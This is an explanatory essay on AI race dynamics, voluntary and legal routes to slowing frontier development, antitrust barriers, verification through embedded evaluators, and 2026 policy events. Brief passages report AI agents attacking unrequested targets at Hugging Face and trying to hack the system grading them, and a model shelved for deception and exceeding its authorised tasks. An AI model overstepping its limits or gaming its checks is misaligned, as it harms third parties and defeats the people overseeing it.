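Armstrong's model gives a rough idea of what each form of collaboration could achieve. Suppose three teams are racing, µ and enmity are both 1, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Each team then chooses a safety level of one third, so the risk of disaster is 67 per cent.

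| Form of collaboration | Change in the model | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three teams at one third | 67% |
| Sharing safety research | Safety costs half as much speed | 33% |
| Common tests or matched speed limits | All three teams must reach 0.5 | 50% |
| One team stops and assists, or two merge | Two teams remain | 50% |
| One international project | One team remains | 0% |

Tests and speed limits share a row because going slower and being safer are the same choice in this model. The rows are not ranked by how much they reduce risk, since a test that required a safety level of 0.8 would reduce it more than a merger.

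### Keeping the projects separate

Six large companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already exchange some safety information through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not belong to it, and neither do any startups, according to Just Security.

Sharing safety research makes precautions easier for everyone. If it raised *g*, the speed at which safety advances, from 0.5 to 0.6 in Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing would become better for both firms at a hazard of 4 per cent a year instead of 5. Sharing has little downside unless the research also makes AI more capable, in which case it speeds up rivals too. Sharing helps less if companies use each other's results but publish few of their own, or ignore any method that would slow them down.

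Shared tests reduce what a company can gain by skipping its own testing. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let US officials examine their most advanced models before release. Testing delays each release, and its expense is hardest on small developers. Tests before release also miss the danger from models that a company uses only internally.

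Companies may also disagree about what counts as passing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough.

Matched limits on speed go further, because they also restrict a company whose models pass every test. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

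Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out one version in detail, which Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others.
3. The others pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and look for a way to reduce it.
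5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Each company gives up some growth this way. The type of limit also matters, because a company that is a year behind can catch up if everyone stops at the same level of capability, but not if everyone moves at the same reduced speed. The leader will usually prefer a limit on speed, and its rivals a limit on capability.

A matched limit fails if an important competitor stays out or if nobody believes the others will comply. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months. No company paused, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

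### Stopping to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" was about to reach AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Such a promise could help a leader be more careful. Suppose everyone knows every team's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and 0.8 ahead of the third. In Armstrong's model, a lead of 0.3 limits the leader's safety level to 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the second team drops out, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20 per cent.

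The company that stops gives up its chance of winning, which is what many of its investors paid for. Under its promise, OpenAI also decides whether a rival shares its values and takes safety seriously. Since every developer can believe it is the careful one, OpenAI might never find a rival that qualifies. The promise depends on an estimate of the rival's chance of success, and the rival has the best evidence about that. It also doesn't clearly apply when OpenAI is just as close to AGI as its rival, which is when the danger is highest in Armstrong's model.

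OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026), though the 2018 charter containing it was still on the company's website in June 2026. Because of that omission, and because nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the promise, a rival deciding how fast to go should give it very little weight.

### Combining projects

A merger reduces the number of teams and ends the rivalry between the merging companies. In the example with three teams, it lowers the risk from 67 to 50 per cent. It may lower the risk further if the combined company gets far enough ahead to slow down safely. However, a merger leaves fewer independent groups to notice each other's mistakes and puts more power in one company. The reduction in teams is also undone if staff who dislike the new company leave and start another one.

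Companies could instead swap shares, so that each gains something if another wins. If that halved enmity, the risk among the three teams would fall to 33 per cent, lower than after a merger. Competition authorities might object to either arrangement, and shares do little to reassure a company that fears its rival would escape the law after winning.

A single international project would remove all pressure to race if every serious competitor joined. If one state stayed out, or a member secretly copied the work into a project of its own, there would again be a race between two teams, which carries a 50 per cent risk in this model. Any mistake in the shared project would also affect everyone. Katzke and Futerman's fear that whoever controls a superintelligence could seize power applies here too, and there would be no rival project to counter them.

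Negotiating and building a joint project could also take years. On Bostrom's figures, if the risk starts at 20 per cent, it would have to fall by about 2 percentage points in each of those years for the delay to benefit the average person alive today. A smaller reduction would be enough if future generations count.

A developer should choose the form of collaboration that addresses the main cause of the race. If companies are skipping tests to meet release dates, a shared test may be enough. If one close competitor is all that keeps the leader from slowing down, that competitor can help most by stopping or merging. If rivals mainly fear what the winner would do with its power, they need an agreement about power and benefits, because a limit on development speed alone would postpone the problem.

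### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies can also react to each other without signing an agreement. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, though not necessarily with the same promise.

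Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own, but has made commitments aimed at following them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

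OpenAI added a different kind of clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety requirements. If a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised to do four things first or at the same time:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
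- keep its safeguards at a more protective level

The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The rewrite could change or remove the clause.

| | OpenAI's clause (2025) | Anthropic's clause (version 3.4) |
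|---|---|---|
| Starting point | OpenAI's usual requirements | Anthropic's own plans |
| What the rival does | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Follows the stricter recommendations |
| Response | OpenAI may relax its requirements | Anthropic aims to follow them too |

OpenAI's clause can discourage a rival from cutting corners, because it can expect to lose part of its advantage if it does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, a developer that expects its rival to respond immediately cannot expect to race alone, so it does better to keep to a shared pause.

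The clause works only if the rival thinks a race would be dangerous. With the same payoffs but no chance of disaster, a race between equals is worth 0 to each side, the same as a shared pause, so a rival that sees no danger would not mind if OpenAI followed it. The clause would then let the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

Anthropic's clause gives rivals a reason to be careful, since their restraint leads to more restraint from Anthropic. It is less useful for getting companies to start showing restraint. If every company had the same clause and none was yet following the stricter recommendations, all of them could race without breaking their promises. One company has to follow the recommendations first, or several have to start at the same time.

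OpenAI's clause is therefore better suited to defending a standard that most companies already meet, and Anthropic's to raising a standard once some companies have raised theirs. Both clauses depend on judging rivals correctly. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would give a rival a chance to correct a mistaken accusation. A company with such a clause should also promise to restore its safeguards once the rival improves, or a temporary lapse could lower standards permanently.

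### Sharing technology between states

No court can force states to keep an agreement, so they need an agreement that each side wants to keep. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader in a technology race share some of its discoveries with a state that is behind. In return, that state agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power for peaceful purposes.

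This arrangement has an advantage over paying a rival to stop, because the rival keeps its ability to race. Suppose a state that is one year behind accepts yearly payments to stop all its research. Two years later, it is three years behind and no longer a threat, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The weaker state can foresee this and will refuse the deal. A single large payment at the start doesn't work either, because the weaker state could take the money and keep racing.

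If the leader instead shares research that is one year old, the weaker state stays about one year behind. The weaker state can start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to keep to the agreement. The two also avoid making the same discoveries twice. The leader has already tested what it shares, so the weaker state doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

When being first is very valuable and smaller advances in AI are also worth a lot, the leader and the state behind it can strike a bargain only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A state far behind poses too little threat to make the leader share, and a state that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. A leader usually can't sell products based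 on a hidden discovery without revealing that it has made one, though it could still use the discovery to move towards transformative AI.

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear states could soon grow enormously, but of the about 40 countries that can build nuclear weapons, only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine chose not to build or keep the weapons. They acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also mattered, and that some critics blame civilian help for spreading weapons technology.

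That criticism is more serious for AI. A power station and a bomb use some of the same materials and knowledge, but inspectors can tell them apart. The methods that make an AI system better at medicine or programming may also bring its owner closer to transformative AI. A leader would therefore need to find discoveries valuable enough to keep the other state satisfied but that don't help it much with the forbidden technology. The model assumes that such discoveries exist and doesn't include spending on AI safety.

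### Deterring a state with the threat of sabotage

States could also deter each other with threats. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to making it dominant. Racing alone then loses most of its value, because a state would spend heavily on a project it could not finish. Unlike most forms of collaboration, deterrence requires no trust and doesn't reduce enmity.

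The main objection is that deterrence needs a clear line and a reliable way to detect when a rival crosses it. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but the decisive step in AI might be a software improvement inside a building that looks the same as before. A state could react too late to stop the project, or react too early and start a war over a false alarm. States that rely on such threats also have reason to hide their projects, which makes a crossing even harder to detect.

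### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to fix prices or limit what they sell. AI companies that agree to slow down would be limiting what they sell, and their good intentions might not protect them in court.

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as those to restrict output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one of these.

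The legal risk depends on the design:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is greatest.

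The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. OpenAI made its stop-and-assist promise unilaterally, but the promise has a similar problem because OpenAI planned to settle the details in agreements with the rival it would help.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have not bought anything from the companies. But to test this, a company would have to risk years of lawsuits and damages of three times the harm.

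On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying users of AI chatbots filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies had agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their subscriptions. Public statements of support are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but the case shows why lawyers may advise companies not to even discuss a shared pace.

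### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Supporters of an exemption argue that existing procedures are too slow. A company can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission to review a plan in advance, but Just Security notes that this often takes months.

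Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks wrote a bill to solve this problem, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay developing or releasing AI, if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were worried about and what they planned to restrict.

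The bill contains several safeguards against misuse. Reducing the risk would have to be essentially the only purpose of the agreement, and the companies would have to prove this if sued. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. However, companies would have to give notice but not wait for approval, and the notices would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not know what the largest companies had agreed. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

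Opponents think an exemption would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably sincere, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which is currently winning. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted a barrier against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

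The suspicion has a sound economic basis. Companies that slow down together save money on computers and research without losing customers to each other, so they might want a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. But a slowdown by the leaders alone would help smaller companies catch up. The leaders gain the most if the agreement includes rules that small companies can't afford to follow, or if members share useful information only with each other. An exemption could reduce this danger if it covered only limits on the most capable models and required the terms to be public.

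The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted antitrust agencies to explain what companies may do. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. Another objected that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The experts were anonymous and the Chamber chose them, so their answers are better evidence of the main arguments than of how many lawyers hold each view.

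The main proposals in 2026 were:

- **New guidance.** The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry in February into how they should judge collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that they specify when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason. Agencies can update guidance more easily than Congress can change a law, but guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits.
- **Faster reviews.** The agencies could answer companies' questions about particular plans more promptly. This would suit a single, well-defined agreement but might still be too slow in an emergency.
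- **A protection limited to information.** An article in Lawfare suggests copying an existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That would help with safety research and warnings, but not necessarily with a joint slowdown.
- **A legal duty to stop.** If Congress required every developer to stop at certain levels of capability, companies that stopped would be obeying the law and not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely to happen soon.

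A legal duty would also solve part of the strategic problem, because an American company that stopped would know that its American rivals had to stop too. The duty would not bind companies in China, so a pause would still require either a treaty or an American lead at least as long as the pause.

Developers can begin without waiting for any of this. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. A company can publish its safety research, submit its models to common tests and announce limits that it will keep whatever its rivals do. If it wants a joint pause, it should ask for a review well before it expects to need the pause, since a review that takes months could use up all of a short lead.

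## Checking whether promises to slow down are kept

A company can announce a limit on its own speed whenever it likes, but the announcement helps only if its rivals believe it. Four questions help to judge a promise to slow down:

1. Does keeping the promise cost the developer anything, such as sales, investment or its place in the race?
2. Would the developer have done the same thing anyway?
3. Can outsiders measure whether the developer is keeping the promise?
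4. Does the promise cover models that the developer has not released?

A promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence that a developer will slow down, because an insincere developer would make it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival is 30 per cent sure that a developer will slow down, and needs to be 44 per cent sure before it does the same, as in the earlier stag hunt. If 90 per cent of sincere developers and 80 per cent of insincere ones would sign a public statement, a signature raises the rival's confidence only to 33 per cent, which is too low to persuade it to slow down. If 60 per cent of sincere developers and 15 per cent of insincere ones would delay a profitable model, a delay raises the rival's confidence to 63 per cent, which is enough.

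A developer can keep a model from its customers and still use it to build the next one, so a promise to slow down that covers only releases may not slow research at all.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and there were no tools for slowing everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

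The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. None of them committed a company to anything, and signing required little of them, so the statement is weak evidence of what any company will do. It may still have helped with trust. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He added that he would like companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

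Some insiders soon went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, he was alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that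 within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

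1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing meant companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He said it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

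Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, and notes that AI shares fell that week. The calls for restraint therefore had some cost, but the whole industry shared it and no company lost ground to its rivals.

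Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, disagreed with the call to slow down. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, since AI companies that limited their research would probably buy fewer chips. Trump also disagreed with the call, and Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

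### What each company promised to do alone

Most of the plan depends on somebody other than the person proposing it.

| Proposal | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic, which committed to this without conditions |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | OpenAI, which said it would follow Anthropic |
| Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Several companies, with government help where the law is an obstacle |
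| An international speed limit | The United States, China and other governments |
| A speed limit in American law | Congress |

Antitrust law is one reason for the conditions on joint limits. It doesn't explain why the only unconditional promises were about evaluators, because it still allows a company to slow down alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time. Competition, the prospect of selling shares to the public and a White House that wants to stay ahead of China all discourage them from doing so.

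Evaluators could verify that a developer has slowed down, which makes it easier for a rival to do the same, but they do not slow anything down by themselves. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment about pace.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluators in Amodei's plan would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would examine a company's finished models and how it trains them, check whether it follows its own safety practices, and report incidents. This would cover unreleased models and let outsiders measure what a company is doing, which few earlier AI safety promises did.

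Anthropic acted on its promise within five weeks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR now had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

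These delays could matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms in an intense rivalry can keep to a slower pace only if the lag is no more than about three months. If a company trains a much stronger model in January and an evaluator's report appears in May, rivals may learn about the model too late to respond. A short, regular notice could be more useful than a long report, and could confirm that the company had stayed within its stated limits without revealing how its models work.

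Both Amodei and Anthropic compare the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But a bank supervisor can order changes with the government's backing, while METR can only use the powers the company agreed to and threaten to publish or walk out. The company can also end the arrangement, so outsiders should treat a sudden end to it or a sharp increase in redactions as a warning.

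METR used its access to review the risk report Anthropic published in August, and said Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up. Outsiders who had only the report would have underestimated the company's pace.

### The record since September

OpenAI gave up the most visible product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

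Shelving a finished model costs money, and outsiders can easily see that it has happened. They can less easily tell whether OpenAI would have shelved the model anyway. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and OpenAI had already delayed an Astra launch to strengthen its safeguards in the week before Amodei's essay. Customers also waited only a short time, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. That is plausible, but its research could have continued at the same speed throughout.

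Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release also set OpenAI back by weeks to months. He cites Fortune for the pauses. A company that stops training to repair a security failure is protecting itself, so the stop is little evidence of whether it would slow down to let safety research catch up. Parrack suggests instead that if a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, a company that slows down may lose little or no time overall.

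OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, and Altman gave safety as the reason. This is another expensive step that anyone can check. Staying private may reduce the pressure for quick results, but a company can delay selling shares and still train models at full speed.

Google kept releasing models quickly, with four releases in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's essay. These releases don't prove that either company broke a promise, since neither had promised to release fewer models. The number of releases is also a poor measure of how fast a company is advancing, because it can release several small improvements in a month, or make a large advance and release nothing.

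METR's estimate is better evidence because it concerns what models can do and draws on internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. At that rate, Anthropic would have to halve its speed just to return to the earlier pace.

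METR's estimate shows that whatever restraint there was had not brought Anthropic back to its earlier pace. It does not show that Anthropic has ignored its own advice. The company disclosed a training delay in November, and its models might have improved even faster without one. The estimate also covers October, only weeks after the essay, and includes gains from decisions Anthropic made much earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers outside the company cannot check how METR reached its figure.

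The hardest thing to establish is what a company would have done without its promise. Companies could make this easier by giving evaluators their plans in advance. If a company recorded in January that it meant to start a large training run in March with a certain amount of computing power, an evaluator could later confirm that it had waited until June. If a company announces a delay only afterwards, the project might just have run late.

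### Amodei's proposed speed limit

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI:

- companies assess the risks of their models
- they submit to testing and auditing
- they admit embedded evaluators
- a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors by itself
- companies and governments pace the frontier more generally

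He still thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, rivals cannot be sure which of these steps Anthropic would stick to if another company got ahead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He mainly objects to Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which good safety practices help a company recruit staff and win customers, which pushes competitors to copy them. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies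 that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race to superintelligence as well, which is a bad trade if its safety standards are still far too low. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

A limit on the speed of AI research also needs a way to measure that speed. Parrack suggests capping the computing power that companies spend on research while letting them sell as much AI as they like. Evaluators could check compliance from a company's own records, and the cap would cover unreleased models. But cutting computing power slows research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much computing power as a competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast. If that relationship held more generally, halving a lab's research computing would slow its research by only about 30 per cent, and halving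 its speed would require cutting computing power by about three-quarters. Better algorithms would weaken the cap further each year unless regulators tightened it.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing by when developers create AI above specified levels of capability. This is closer to what people fear, and developers could not get round it with better algorithms. But it is harder to check, because an evaluator has to measure capability during training, and a developer may not know that a model will cross a level until it has.

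A limit on self-improvement raises a similar difficulty, because AI already does part of the research at these companies and the law would have to specify how much is too much. Evaluators could record how many research decisions people still make and how long they spend on them, but a company could keep people nominally in charge while they approve whatever the AI proposes. A workable law might combine a cap on computing power, which is easy to verify, with capability tests that could trigger a tighter cap.

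### How far a lead over China allows companies to slow down

In his first essay, Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. His reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), was that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent and, if they avoided those, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

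Suppose the American lead is three months and both sides would otherwise advance equally fast. American companies could stop for three months or go at half speed for six. Either way, they would reach every later level of capability three months later than otherwise, and Chinese projects would have caught up. The lead therefore limits the total delay, and a milder slowdown only spreads it over a longer period.

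Current estimates of the lead are short:

- The researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models that the public can use. Kimi is the best model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download.
- The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a larger gap in cybersecurity.
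- Parrack puts the lead in research at a few months.

Raschka and Epoch AI compared publicly available models, so their estimates leave out unreleased ones on either side. If American companies have the stronger unreleased models, their lead is longer than estimated. The lead could also disappear suddenly if China stole a leading model, which is why Parrack wants American companies to use some of the time it gives them to improve their security.

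On any of these estimates, the lead is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. If his rule is right, American companies alone can provide perhaps three to six months. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that lengthen the lead, such as the export controls on advanced chips that he supports.

Several people dispute the rule. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing frontier AI development in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use. If Chinese projects lost one month of progress for every two that American companies gave up, a three-month lead would allow a six-month delay. For the same lead to allow a delay of a full year, Chinese projects would have to lose nine months of progress.

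Parrack thinks the rule measures the wrong lead. He puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, and Anthropic itself has written that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. On his estimate of research speed, an American lab could slow to about 53 per cent of its full speed and still keep pace with a Chinese competitor. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

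Parrack's estimate is hard to reconcile with the present gap. If American labs advanced 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead would grow by nearly six months every year, but it is still only a few months. The estimate is for labs of equal capability, though, and a lab that is behind can often move faster because the leader has already shown what works. Chinese companies may be keeping up this way, or by training on the outputs of American models. Either explanation supports the AI Futures Project's argument that the follower's speed depends partly on the leader.

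The American advantage in computing power is also less secure than it looks. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computers in one project while American companies stayed separate, or if export controls failed. In the first case, a single American company might no longer have much more computing power than the Chinese project, even if the United States as a whole had nine times as much as China.

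Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead consists of. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles. Drones need minerals, factories and trained crews as well as AI. A lead of a few months matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, and Amodei does not specify what that would be. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act, and cites a report that China might attack American interests or move against Taiwan before the lead became permanent.

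These objections weaken the rule as a precise limit, but the worry behind it remains. A government with a three-month lead that slowed down by a year would be relying on China to slow down too, for whatever reason. Slowing down in stages and checking the gap at each one would be safer. An unchanged gap after the first two months would be evidence that the rule was too strict.

An agreement with China would loosen the limit directly. Amodei thinks the most feasible kind would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder to get, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. As a modest first step,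 the two governments plan to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not limit speed, but each side would learn how promptly and honestly the other reports its accidents.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

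| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

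Nothing in these commitments limits speed. A company could meet every deadline while doubling its research computing and releasing a model each week. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A strict control, such as a promise not to deploy a model internally until it passes certain tests, could still delay a particular model. The plans, when they appear, should make it clearer whether any company adopts such a control.

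The commitments also require little of some companies. An auditor's fee is tiny for companies of this size, and Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside evaluators access before they agreed to the December deadlines. The accord may change more at Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, if they had no comparable arrangement.

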